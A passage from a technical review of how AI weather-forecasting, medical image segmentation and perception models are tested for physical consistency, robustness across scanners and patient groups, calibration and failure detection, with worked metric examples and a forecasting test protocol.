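A forecast can have a low error and still describe a physically impossible atmosphere. This matters for extremes because a flood or storm-surge model may use the forecast's wind and pressure together.

#### Wind and pressure

Above the lowest layer of air, the winds around a tropical cyclone nearly satisfy the gradient-wind balance:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

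$Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $r$ the distance from the centre, $V$ the wind speed around it, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ represents the Earth's rotation. At 20 degrees latitude and 50 km from the centre, a wind of 50 metres per second requires the pressure surface to rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre outwards. If a model forecasts that wind with half that slope, the forecast wind, the forecast slope or both must be wrong, because half the slope matches a wind of 35 metres per second.

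ERA5 satisfied this balance for Category 5 storms, but FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the storm's centre. The version trained on all storms followed the balance no more closely than the one trained without strong storms, although it forecast their strength much better. Enforcing the balance might therefore make forecasts more realistic without helping the model predict kinds of storms missing from its training data.

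Newer models do better on a weaker test, in which Chalumeau and colleagues ranked storms by wind and by central pressure and compared the two rankings. The correlation was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses. Stronger winds therefore go with lower pressure, as they should, but the wind could still be wrong for a given pressure. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* examined storms that hit the UK in February 2020 and found a related weakness in Pangu-Weather and GraphCast. Both forecast surface winds at least as well as ECMWF's ensemble average, but their errors in physically linked variables were less closely related.

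#### Energy at small scales

Decancq and colleagues reduce the power spectrum to a single score. For each size of weather feature, they divide the forecast's energy by the true energy and take the absolute value of the base-10 logarithm. They then average these values across all sizes and subtract the result from 1. A model with half the correct energy at every size scores about 0.7.

The physics-based models scored almost perfectly. FuXi had the lowest average error for temperature, but its forecasts were among the smoothest. Its score dropped sharply between days 10 and 11, when it switches to a network trained for longer forecasts. A weather service that chose a model by average error would have picked FuXi, which predicted less than 10% of the extreme heat at most forecast lengths.

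The researchers also saw fine-grained noise in forecasts from FuXi and Aurora, and suggest that large attention windows caused it. They contrast these models with AIFS, but AIFS also uses windowed attention. Only an experiment that changed the windows and nothing else could show whether they caused the noise.

#### Growth of small errors

In the real atmosphere, differences too small to measure grow until two nearly identical starting states lead to different weather. A model that smooths its forecasts can suppress this growth. Suppose an error of 0.01°C doubles every day in the atmosphere but only every two days in the model. It would reach 1°C in about seven days in the atmosphere and about 13 in the model. An ensemble built from small changes to the starting data would then be much too confident in the second week.

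Decancq and colleagues found that forecasts started at different times diverged less in AI models than in physics-based ones. Over most of the globe, FuXi's temperatures varied 25% to 75% less than real temperatures. This is indirect evidence of how fast small differences grow in the models, because a model that drifts towards normal weather will show the same pattern. A direct test is to run the model twice with a tiny change to the starting data, measure how fast the difference grows at each scale, and do the same with a physics-based model.

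### A test protocol for a forecasting service

The figures in this protocol are examples that a service should adapt to its own hazards.

1. **Define the events before running the models.** Set thresholds for each hazard from station records, and score every day of at least one full year. Report the number of separate weather events as well as the number of grid cells.
2. **Withhold the strongest events.** Retrain the model without its strongest storms, and also without a random sample of the same size. One FourCastNet took about a week to train on four graphics processors, so all 25 needed about 700 processor-days. Fine-tuning a finished model is cheaper but less conclusive, because the model has already seen the storms.
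3. **Add storms that haven't happened.** Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting data for Hurricane Fiona (2022) until a weather model turned it towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Run such cases in a physics-based model too, since the storm may be a product of the model that made it.
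4. **Search the training data for similar events elsewhere.** If the worst plausible storm for a region has no equal anywhere in the data, treat the AI forecast of its strength as unproven.
5. **Group the results by record margin.** For heat, use margins of up to 1°C, 1 to 3°C and more than 3°C. If the underestimate grows from group to group, don't use the model alone for record warnings.
6. **Count false alarms as well as misses.** Suppose a record falls on one day in 1,000, and a model catches nine out of ten but also forecasts a record on 1% of other days. In 10,000 days it gives 9 correct warnings and about 100 false ones. Residents who receive 11 false warnings for every correct one may stop responding.
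7. **Check wind against pressure, energy at each scale and the growth of small errors.** Repeat these checks after every update, at each forecast length the service uses.
8. **Run a physics-based ensemble in parallel.** Zhang and colleagues recommend this, and also found that AI models tend to miss the same records, so a second AI model is a poor backup. Alet and colleagues found that combining their model with the existing, mostly physics-based guidance improved intensity forecasts by 6% on average over that guidance alone, and that at longer lead times the guidance did better than their model.

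The service also needs a rule for when the two ensembles disagree. For instance, if either one gives at least a 10% chance of crossing a dangerous threshold, a forecaster should compare both with the latest observations before deciding whether to warn. This rule will catch more events than either ensemble alone but will also raise more alarms, so the service should test it on past years with the same count of hits, misses and false alarms. If the physics-based ensemble shows danger and the AI ensemble does not, the forecaster should not dismiss the warning just because the AI model has the better average score.

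## Test medical segmentation on patients and scanners it was not trained on

Forecasters learn from observations within days whether a weather forecast was right, but a hospital has nothing to compare a tumour outline with unless a clinician also draws one by hand. A hospital can therefore use a faulty segmentation network for months without noticing. Most of the evidence has to come from tests on scans that experts have already outlined, and these tests are only useful if the patients, scanners and scan settings resemble the hospital's own.

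By late 2026, such tests had shown that both transformers and CNNs became much less accurate when the type of scan changed. CNNs achieved most of the best results on scans from hospitals that were not in the training data.

### How a transformer outlines a structure

Swin UNETR segments a scan without help from a user. The software first resamples the scan to the voxel spacing used in training, then cuts it into overlapping blocks, because a whole CT scan rarely fits in a graphics processor's memory. Dividing a block of 96 voxels a side into patches of two voxels a side gives 48 × 48 × 48 = 110,592 tokens. The encoder reduces this grid to three tokens a side before the decoder enlarges it.

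The network then scores each label, such as liver, tumour or background, for every voxel. The software averages the scores where blocks overlap, picks the highest-scoring label for each voxel and converts the result back to the original spacing. Nobody gives the network a location to search, so it can miss a tumour or outline one that isn't there.

Segment Anything needs a prompt from the user, such as a click or a box. Its ViT encodes the image once, and a small second network turns the click, or two corners of the box, into prompt tokens. A decoder lets the prompt tokens and image tokens attend to each other and produces an outline. A click is more ambiguous than a box. For example, a click on a liver tumour could mean the tumour or the whole liver, so the model can return several candidate outlines with an estimated quality for each.

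The person who places the prompt has already decided that there is something to outline and roughly where it is, so a test with good prompts measures only how well the model outlines it.

### What the Dice score hides

Suppose a liver fills 1,000,000 voxels, including a lesion of 500. If the voxels are one millimetre across, the lesion is about 10 millimetres wide. A network outlines the liver perfectly but leaves out the lesion. If $X$ is the correct outline and $Y$ the network's, the Dice score is

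$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2|X\cap Y|}{|X|+|Y|}=\frac{2\times999{,}500}{1{,}000{,}000+999{,}500}=0.9997$$

If the lesion had its own label, its Dice score would be 0.

The size of a structure also affects its Dice score. An outline that is one millimetre too small on every side scores 0.95 for a spherical structure 60 millimetres across, but 0.68 for one 10 millimetres across. A requirement such as "Dice above 0.8" can therefore be too lenient for a liver and too strict for a small tumour.

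Boundary distances measure the error in millimetres. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. A single stray voxel can make this value huge, so many researchers report the 95th percentile (HD95) instead. However, HD95 can miss a real error that affects less than 5% of the boundary.

Another measure is the normalised surface Dice, the share of both boundaries that lies within a tolerance $\tau$ of the other. Danaee, Niethammer and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation*, write it as

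$$\text{NSD}=\frac{|S_X\cap B_Y^{(\tau)}|+|S_Y\cap B_X^{(\tau)}|}{|S_X|+|S_Y|}$$

where $S_X$ and $S_Y$ are the boundaries, and $B_X^{(\tau)}$ and $B_Y^{(\tau)}$ are the bands within $\tau$ of them. With a tolerance of 2 millimetres, a score of 0.95 means that 95% of the boundary is close enough. The other 5% could be 3 millimetres off or 30, so the Hausdorff distance is still necessary.

For patients with several tumours, lesion-level detection counts how many lesions the network found and how many false ones it added. If a patient has one metastasis 30 millimetres across and four that are each 5 millimetres across, a network that outlines only the large one has a Dice score of 0.99 but has found only one of the five lesions.

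| Use | Measures to ask for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy | Boundary distance for each target and organ, and the resulting change in dose | A shift of a few millimetres can underdose a tumour or put healthy tissue in the beam |
| Surgery planning | Boundary distance near the planned cut, and whether vessels are complete | A missing branch of a vein hardly changes the Dice score but could cause bleeding |
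| Tumour tracking | Lesions found, false lesions per scan, and volume error on repeat scans | A new 5 mm lesion can change the treatment |

Tumour tracking also requires the errors to stay the same over time. If a new scanner makes the outline of a 20-millimetre tumour one millimetre smaller all round, its measured volume falls by 27%. The patient would appear to be responding to treatment even though the tumour had not changed.

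An assessor should also ask how a study scored cases in which the network outlined nothing, because the boundary distance is then undefined. Leaving these cases out would reward a network for missing tumours. *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a competition to outline breast tumours on MRI, gave each empty outline a Dice score of 0 and a boundary distance of 150 millimetres.

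### An audit of Segment Anything

Basu (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts*, tested Segment Anything with a ViT-Base encoder on spleen segmentation. Basu altered 1,051 slices from 41 CT volumes in ten ways, with two settings each for blur, noise, resolution, contrast and brightness, to imitate differences between scanners.

On the original slices, the average Dice score was 0.9145, and seven slices (0.67%) scored below 0.5. The alterations made almost no difference. The most harmful one lowered the average to 0.9134, and the stronger blur raised it to 0.9221, perhaps by removing noise. None significantly increased the share of failures.

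The main weakness is that Basu drew each prompt box around the expert's outline, which was the correct answer, so the model received the spleen's exact position, width and height. An ellipse fills 79% of the box around it, so a program that coloured in the whole box would score 0.88 for an elliptical organ without using the image. A spleen is less regular and would score lower, but the box still reveals much of the answer. The box also stayed correct however much the image deteriorated, whereas a person or a detection network might misplace it on a poor scan. Basu describes the result as an upper bound and calls for separate tests of automatically generated boxes.

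Basu tested only slices that contain spleen, so the test could not show whether the model outlines a spleen where there is none. The model failed mostly on slices with very little spleen, such as those near the ends of the organ. These slices contribute little to the spleen's total volume, but they determine how far up and down a radiotherapy plan treats or avoids the organ.

The 95% confidence interval, 0.909 to 0.919, is also too narrow. Basu resampled slices as if they were independent, but there are about 26 from each patient, and they resemble one another. With $n$ slices, $m$ per patient and a correlation $\rho$ between the scores of slices from the same patient, the effective number is

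$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With an illustrative $\rho$ of 0.3, the 1,051 slices carry about as much information as 125 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 0.900 to 0.929.

Basu also compared Segment Anything with published results for specialist networks. Segment Anything again received boxes taken from the correct answers. The conditions differed, so the gaps are approximate.

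| Structure | Segment Anything | Specialist network | Segment Anything scores below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spleen, CT | 0.914 | 0.963 | 0.7% |
| Kidney tumour, CT | 0.837 | 0.886 | 3.5% |
| Liver, CT | 0.853 | 0.943 | 2.3% |
| Brain tumour, MRI | 0.515 | 0.874 | 39.3% |

The specialist figures for the spleen, liver and brain tumour come from nnU-Net, a CNN. Segment Anything scored lower even though it was given the box. It was stable on the spleen but not on brain tumours, where it often included the swelling around the tumour.

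### When the scan type, scanner or hospital changes

Some real changes between scans are more severe than blur and noise. Many CT patients receive an injection of contrast agent, which makes blood vessels and some tumours stand out. Without it, the brightness difference that a network learned to use may almost disappear.

*CRISP* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a baseline model trained on contrast-enhanced scans could segment lung blood vessels in scans without contrast. The baseline scored 74.47 Dice points out of 100 on contrast-enhanced scans and 33.26 on 101 scans without contrast. It is a CNN, DeepLabv3+ with a small MobileNetV2 backbone, so the drop doesn't show how a transformer would have done. A larger CNN might also have lost less.

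The proposed remedy, CRISP, adds random noise to the network's internal features ten times and compares the results. Voxels that always score in the top band form a core that is almost certainly vessel. Voxels that score above the lowest band at least once mark the outer limit of where vessels could be. The network receives both regions as extra input and segments the scan again, usually about three times, until the two regions nearly coincide. This raised the score on non-contrast scans to 59.46, with no such scans used in training, but took about six times as much computation.

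A score of 59 is still 19 points below CRISP's score with contrast. Fang and colleagues also report that the share of scans scoring below 50 fell from 97.4% to 6.5%. Those percentages are possible with 77 scans but not with the stated 101, so some cases may be missing from the analysis.

Adding a large pretrained transformer doesn't guarantee robustness. IPLC, one of the competing methods, uses a medical version of Segment Anything to correct the network's outlines, then retrains the network on the corrected outlines. This raised the score on scans without contrast to 41.33, but it lowered the score from 65.15 to 59.92 when the shift was from healthy lungs to those of COVID-19 patients.

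Changing the scanner manufacturer reduced accuracy less. Fang and colleagues trained the same CNN on heart MRI scans from Siemens machines and tested it on three other makes. Its average Dice score across three parts of the heart was about 80 on Philips, 79 on GE and 83 on Canon. Adding labelled scans from the new make to the training data raised the score by 5 to 8 points, a rough estimate of how much the unfamiliar scanner had lowered it.

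#### Multi-hospital comparisons

In the MAMA-MIA challenge, teams trained breast-tumour segmentation models on scans from 1,506 patients in the United States. They then submitted their software for a single final test on scans they had never seen, from 516 patients at hospitals in Spain, Poland and Lithuania. The top three entries were CNNs built on nnU-Net. The fourth was a pretrained three-dimensional ViT with 598 million weights, and the fifth was a small U-Net with 4.8 million.

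This ranking doesn't isolate the effect of attention. The winning CNN was pretrained on 4,799 other breast MRI scans, and the teams prepared their images differently. The ranking also combined accuracy with equality between patient groups, although the top four would have been the same on accuracy alone. Networks of every kind had trouble with small or faint tumours and with breast implants, and the gap between the best five and worst five entries was largest on small tumours.

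An earlier benchmark shows how much the choice of test hospital matters. In *Touchstone Benchmark*, Bassi, Li and colleagues (2024) asked developers to train their own networks on the same 5,195 CT scans from 76 hospitals, and then tested the networks on scans from Johns Hopkins Hospital in the United States and University Hospital Basel in Switzerland. The table gives average Dice scores for nine abdominal structures.

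| Network | Type | Johns Hopkins (5,160 scans) | Basel (743 scans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNeXt | CNN | 89.2 | 80.9 |
| STU-Net-L | CNN | 89.0 | 83.0 |
| U-Net in nnU-Net | CNN | 88.9 | 82.3 |
| MedFormer | Hybrid | 89.0 | 80.0 |
| Swin UNETR with text labels | Hybrid | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Swin UNETR | Hybrid | 84.8 | 55.8 |
| UNETR | Hybrid | 83.3 | 46.8 |
| SAM-Adapter | ViT, slice by slice | 73.4 | 28.8 |

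A hospital that had seen only the Johns Hopkins results would have badly misjudged both Swin UNETR and SAM-Adapter, a modified Segment Anything. Swin UNETR was about 4 points behind the best CNNs at Johns Hopkins, but about 27 points behind at Basel, whose data mixed scans with and without contrast. SAM-Adapter's score for the right kidney was 90.4 at Johns Hopkins and 8.5 at Basel.

But attention can't be the whole explanation, because MedFormer also uses it and performed well. The two versions of Swin UNETR differ by almost 19 points at Basel, which suggests the surrounding software and training matter a great deal. Bassi and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the CNNs did well because of convolution or because of nnU-Net's configuration.

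#### Finding pancreatic tumours

In *BenchX*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 12 segmentation networks on 85,355 CT scans from six sources. They counted a scan as positive if the network labeled more than a set number of voxels as pancreatic tumour. This measures detection, not the accuracy of the outline, and a network gets credit even if it marks the wrong place in a scan that contains a tumour.

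The table shows results from a Californian source, separately for venous-phase scans (taken when contrast agent has reached the veins) and scans without contrast. A false alarm is a tumour reported in a scan that contains none.

| Network | Type | Tumours found, venous | False alarms, venous | Tumours found, no contrast | False alarms, no contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedNeXt | CNN | 71% | 9% | 14% | 2% |
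| nnU-Net | CNN | 54% | 13% | 31% | 15% |
| Swin UNETR-B | Hybrid | 70% | 23% | 26% | 29% |
| UNETR | Hybrid | 64% | 29% | 8% | 10% |
| VSmTrans | Hybrid | 7% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

On scans taken without contrast, Swin UNETR-B reported tumours slightly more often when there were none than when there were, so its output was useless for detecting them. MedNeXt, the best network overall, missed six out of seven tumours. VSmTrans found almost none, although it had been among the best networks on scans from another American source, where it found 81% of tumours in patients aged 60 to 80.

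These percentages come from few tumours. They are consistent with about 28 tumours in the venous scans and 36 in the scans without contrast, although the Californian source has 42,096 scans. MedNeXt's fall from about 20 of 28 to 5 of 36 is too large to blame on chance, but chance could explain many of the smaller differences between networks.

Chen and colleagues mainly compare hospitals by F1, a score that combines missed tumours with false alarms. The best networks scored about 70% to 74% on three sources and 30% to 35% on the other three. F1 also depends on how common tumours are. A network that finds 70% of tumours and gives false alarms on 10% of healthy scans would have an F1 of 78% if half the patients had a tumour, but 39% if one in 20 did. Some of the apparent drop between hospitals may therefore be due to tumours being rarer, so an assessor should compare the detection and false-alarm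 rates separately.

### Results by age, sex and ethnicity

In BenchX, both types of network found a smaller share of tumours in younger patients. On data from a US East Coast source, the hybrid Swin UNETR-B found 51% of tumours in patients aged 21 to 40 and 85% in those over 80. The CNN nnU-Net found 52% and 86%. Since the gap was almost the same for both networks, it probably comes from the patients or the training data. Chen and colleagues suggest that younger patients' smaller organs make tumours harder to separate from nearby tissue.

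Age had the opposite effect on organ segmentation. Bassi and colleagues found that, for every network they tested, Dice scores began to fall when patients reached their fifties. A product that outlines both organs and tumours could therefore perform worse on organs in older patients and on tumours in younger ones.

The evidence on ethnicity is harder to interpret because some groups had so few tumours. The percentages and false-alarm counts show that the Stanford Hospital data included only two tumours in Black patients and one in Pacific Islander patients. Chen and colleagues describe racial gaps as severe because most of the networks found neither of the tumours in Black patients, but when a network misses both of two tumours, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 0% to 84%. On the East Coast source, MedNeXt found 55% of tumours in Black patients and 43% in White patients, the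 reverse of the Stanford result. BenchX shows how few patients from some groups even a large collection can contain, but it doesn't establish how large the racial gap in detection is.

The Johns Hopkins test in Touchstone was much larger. Averaged over all 19 networks, Dice scores were significantly lower for African American patients than for White patients, and the median was lower for women than for men. However, many of the best networks showed no significant difference between African American and White patients, and nnU-Net, STU-Net and several others showed no significant difference between the sexes.

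Danaee and colleagues tested directly whether training data causes such gaps. They trained networks to outline the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain, with separate networks for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each was trained on about 30 brain scans from one group, then tested on 78 people from all four. UNesT, which has a transformer encoder, was significantly more accurate when it was trained on patients of the same race as the test patient. Matching by race made little difference to the accuracy of nnU-Net.

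This result is the clearest sign here of a weakness in a transformer, but it comes from one structure and one small dataset. Danaee and colleagues used each network's default settings, so UNesT trained for 50,000 rounds and nnU-Net for 1,000, and their augmentation differed. An older method that uses neither network type also did better with matched patients, so the effect doesn't require attention.

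Two audits of the automated outlines released with the MAMA-MIA challenge's American training data found differences between patient groups. *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (2025) reports significant differences by age and ethnicity, and warns that pooling hospitals can hide an ethnic gap at one of them. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found lower scores for younger patients, and showed that networks trained on such outlines can amplify the bias. nnU-Net produced the automated outlines, so these findings concern a CNN. In the challenge itself, Garrucho and colleagues found no systematic differences by age, menopausal status or breast density. This doesn't contradict the audits, because the challenge tested other networks on European patients and did not score ethnicity.

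Fairness scores can also mislead. The challenge used the difference between the best and worst subgroup averages, which chance alone makes positive. Suppose a network is equally good at all ages, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and each of five age groups has 50 patients. The expected difference is then about 0.07, which could be mistaken for bias. An assessor should therefore ask for each group's size and confidence interval.

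Clinical differences can matter more than demographics or the choice of network. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 brain-tumour segmentation networks on 648 patients. Differences between patients accounted for 31% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the measure, and those between networks accounted for 4% to 22%. Scores for some tumour regions were much lower in patients who didn't have glioblastoma, the most common aggressive type. Scores were also lower for patients who had only had a biopsy than for those whose surgeons had removed the whole visible tumour. Sex had a small effect, and age had no consistent effect. A hospital that treats many slow-growing tumours should therefore test a network on those tumours separately before relying on its overall average score.

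### Common flaws in published validation

Many test sets are too small. Bassi and colleagues point out that several well-known CT datasets set aside fewer than 100 scans for testing. Suppose a supplier tests a product on 40 patients and reports an average Dice score of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The 95% confidence interval is

$$0.90\pm2.02\times\frac{0.08}{\sqrt{40}}=0.874\text{ to }0.926$$

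where 2.02 is the multiplier for a sample of 40. A rival that averaged 0.88 on another 40 patients might be just as good. If both products processed the same patients, the supplier should calculate the interval for the difference within each patient, which is usually much narrower.

A test on 40 patients gives even less information about rare failures. If two outlines were dangerously wrong, the observed failure rate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 17%. If none were, the rule of three still gives a 95% upper limit of 7.5%. Hospitals most need to know how often outlines are dangerously wrong, and a supplier that reports only the average leaves this out.

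Some researchers also mix slices from the same patient between the training and test sets. Neighbouring slices look almost the same, so the network is partly tested on near-copies of its training images. If software randomly assigns 80% of slices to training, a test slice from the middle of a scan has a 96% chance of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. Researchers can avoid this by putting all of a patient's slices in the same set. Repeat scans must stay together too, as they did in BenchX.

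Scans from public test sets can also end up in training data in another way. Bassi and colleagues explain that researchers have added scans from the BTCV and Medical Segmentation Decathlon test sets to newer public training collections. A network trained or pretrained on those collections may then be tested on scans it was trained on. The risk is greater for large pretrained transformers, because their developers gather scans from many sources. The developer should be able to list those sources.

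The reference outlines may come from software. In BenchX, where a source had no expert outlines, two AI models first searched each scan, and radiologists then reviewed the scans on which the models disagreed and about 5% of the rest. If both models missed a tumour, the scan would usually have stayed in the data as healthy, which makes detection rates look better than they are. A supplier should therefore say who drew the reference outlines and whether those people had seen an automatic outline first.

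### Evidence from clinical use

Few of these tests measure what happens when a clinician works with the outlines. Ansari and colleagues found that research on medical transformers included little clinical evaluation, limited testing at outside hospitals and weak analysis of uncertainty. The Dice score can't replace clinical evaluation because it doesn't measure how long an outline takes to correct. If two outlines both score 0.90, one might take ten seconds to correct because it has a single large error on a few slices, while the other might take ten minutes because it has small errors on every slice.

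There is some evidence that reviewers miss errors. AI produced the outlines for Touchstone's training scans, and radiologists revised them. Feedback from the participating teams later revealed errors in 32.4% of the aorta outlines and 2.6% of the kidney outlines. Some were AI mistakes that nobody had corrected, and others arose because the source datasets disagreed about which parts of the aorta to include. After Bassi and colleagues reduced the aorta errors to 5.4%, a CNN trained on the revised outlines scored 88.0 for the aorta at Johns Hopkins, up from 81.4. The error rate could be quite different in a clinic, because these reviewers were preparing a dataset rather than treating patients.

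A good clinical study would have the same clinicians outline some patients from scratch and correct automatic outlines for others, in random order. It would record three things:

- the total time, including the time spent checking outlines that needed no change
- the size and location of the edits in millimetres
- the share of known errors that the clinicians missed.

To measure how often clinicians miss segmentation errors, researchers have to plant some, because otherwise nobody knows which errors the clinicians overlooked. A small number of planted errors gives an imprecise estimate. If clinicians catch all 30 planted errors, for example, their true miss rate could still be 10%.

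The rate at which clinicians miss errors can change even if the software doesn't. Suppose 3% of automatic outlines contain a serious error and clinicians catch 80% of them. Six patients in 1,000 would then have a bad outline in their treatment plan. If clinicians come to trust the product and catch only 60%, the number doubles to 12. A study of a few weeks might not detect this, so a hospital should repeat the planted-error test after a year of use. The test is equally necessary for transformers and CNNs.

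#### Clearance summaries and reports of harm

A 510(k) summary compares a product with an earlier device, states the product's intended use, and briefly describes the manufacturer's tests. For a segmentation product, it may give the number of test scans and an average Dice score for each organ. It doesn't normally include results for each patient, so a hospital can't calculate how the product would perform on its own mix of cases.

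Information about the patients is often missing too. Ruffle and colleagues cite an analysis of 691 devices cleared by the US regulator, 95.5% of which had no reported demographics for the patients used to evaluate them. The manufacturers may still have tested different demographic groups without reporting it. A hospital can ask for the number of test patients by age, sex, ethnicity, scanner make and contrast phase, and for the worst outline for each organ. It should also ask whether any test patient came from a hospital that supplied training scans.

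The US regulator publishes reports of harm and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE. The reports don't include how often hospitals used each product, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Errors in outlines are also unlikely to reach the database. If a clinician corrects the error, no harm follows, and if nobody notices it, a tumour may return years later for reasons that are hard to trace. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe.

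A hospital can collect better evidence by saving both the automatic outline and the approved one for every patient, with the software version, scanner and contrast phase. It could then see a sudden increase in edits within weeks of an update or a change of scanner. These records won't show errors that clinicians failed to correct, so a second clinician should also outline a random sample of patients without seeing the automatic result.

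## Check whether the system detects its own failures

A second clinician who outlines a random sample of patients will find only some of the bad outlines. A runtime monitor, a component that checks a model during use, could pick out the cases most likely to be wrong. An unreliable network can then be safe to use if the warning comes early enough for a person or another system to act. In weather forecasting, the spread of an ensemble provides some of this warning, but cars and segmentation products need other methods.

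By late 2026, failure monitors could rank medical segmentations by risk of error well enough to guide a reviewer, but NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, doubted that Tesla's monitor worked in glare, fog and dust. The evidence doesn't show that vision transformers are generally better than CNNs at signalling their own errors.

### Calibration

A network is well calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies. Of the objects it reports with 80% confidence, for instance, 80% should be real. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts $N$ predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

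$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$. Suppose a detector reports 60 objects with 95% confidence, of which 54 (90%) are real, and 40 objects with 70% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are real. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't help find its errors. For example, a detector that gives every object 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't distinguish the correct detections from the wrong ones.

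Some comparisons favour transformers. In *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025), a ViT had a lower calibration error than a ResNet on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, even after the researchers made the photographs up to 50% darker or brighter. On another measure of calibration, which network did better depended on the brightness. ResNet is also an old CNN, so this comparison has the same weakness as the early accuracy comparisons.

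*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older networks (ResNet, ViT and Swin) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, which is a CNN, and the transformers BEiT and EVA). On ordinary photographs, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and the ViT 81.8%, but ConvNeXt had the higher expected calibration error (ECE), 0.094 against 0.038. The newer networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied.

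The pattern changed under distribution shift. On photographs with 19 kinds of simulated damage, calibration error rose with severity in the older networks and fell in the newer ones. On ImageNet-V2, a separately collected set of photographs, the error rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer ones. Each group contains a CNN and two transformers, so the difference can't be due to attention. Newer designs, more pretraining and different training methods are more likely causes.

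A system's calibration error can fall even as the system becomes more dangerous. Suppose an underconfident network averages 80% confidence and 88% accuracy on clear images, but 76% confidence and 78% accuracy in fog. Its calibration error falls from 0.08 to 0.02, while its error rate nearly doubles, from 12% to 22%.

Developers can correct confidence after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen using held-out data, before the softmax. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the ViT's to 0.021, but it raised EVA's by 0.018 and 0.034 under the two most severe levels of damage. The foggy example shows why, since a correction that adds 8 points of confidence to match the clear images would leave the network 6 points overconfident in fog. A car maker that corrects confidence using daytime images therefore has to check it again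 at night and in fog.

Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned CNNs and vision transformers on four medical datasets of X-rays, ultrasound, skin images and OCT (a scan that uses light). Both old and new CNNs were consistently better calibrated than the transformers. The networks classified whole images, so the result may not apply to segmentation, but it is a good reason not to assume that a network that is well calibrated on photographs will be well calibrated in a hospital.

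Training can improve a model's calibration without changing its architecture. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes a training method that improved the calibration of three transformers, including under distribution shift, on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A network can also be confident about an image unlike anything in its training data. Out-of-distribution detection scores each input by how unusual it is. Researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one.

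Suppose four ordinary road images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and two unfamiliar ones score 4 and 7. The unfamiliar image scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. The alarm has to go off at scores of 4 and above to catch both unfamiliar images, so it also flags the ordinary image that scored 6. Even with this high AUROC, the system raises false alarms on a quarter of ordinary images, which is more than drivers would tolerate.

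An unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily cause a failure. A car may handle its first snowy street perfectly and then miss a pedestrian on an ordinary dark road.

Recent research doesn't settle whether transformers detect their own failures better than CNNs do. *Catalyst* (2026) tests its detection method only on CNNs and says that adapting it to transformers would take substantial research and engineering. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) applies another method to DINOv2, a standard ViT and Swin, but not to a CNN. A developer who replaces a CNN with a transformer may therefore have to replace the detection method too, and test the new one from scratch.

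The monitor can also be a separate network. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested large pretrained image encoders on unexpected road obstacles and simulated rain, and found them fast enough for real-time use. A convolutional encoder (ResNet-50) and a transformer (ViT-B/32) ran at about the same speed, roughly 63 images a second.

### Risk and coverage

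A monitor is useful if the error rate is lower among the cases it doesn't flag than among all cases. A risk-coverage curve plots risk, the error rate among the cases the system keeps without review, against coverage, the share of cases it keeps. If a network makes 10 errors in 100 cases and a monitor sends 20 of those cases, including 8 of the errors, to a reviewer, coverage is 80% and risk falls from 10% to 2.5% (2 errors in 80 cases).

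Researchers often define an outline's risk as 1 minus its Dice score. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over every level of coverage. Suppose four outlines have risks of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.70. The table compares a perfect ranking with one that puts the worst outline second.

| Outlines kept | Risk with a perfect ranking | Risk with the worst outline second |
|---|---|---|
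| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.283 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Average (AURC) | 0.119 | 0.240 |

The difference between the two averages, 0.121, is the excess AURC, which would be zero for a perfect monitor. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) chose the AURC as its main measure because no other measure it considered reflects both the quality of the outlines and the ranking.

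Results on heart scans in *SegWithU* (2026) show why segmentation quality has to count. One existing method, test-time augmentation, segments several altered copies of a scan and measures how much the results differ. It distinguished wrong voxels from right ones slightly better than an ensemble of separately trained networks (AUROC 0.983 against 0.981). But its outlines had an average Dice score of 0.66, compared with 0.91 for the ensemble, and its AURC was more than three times as high.

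### Predicting which outlines are bad

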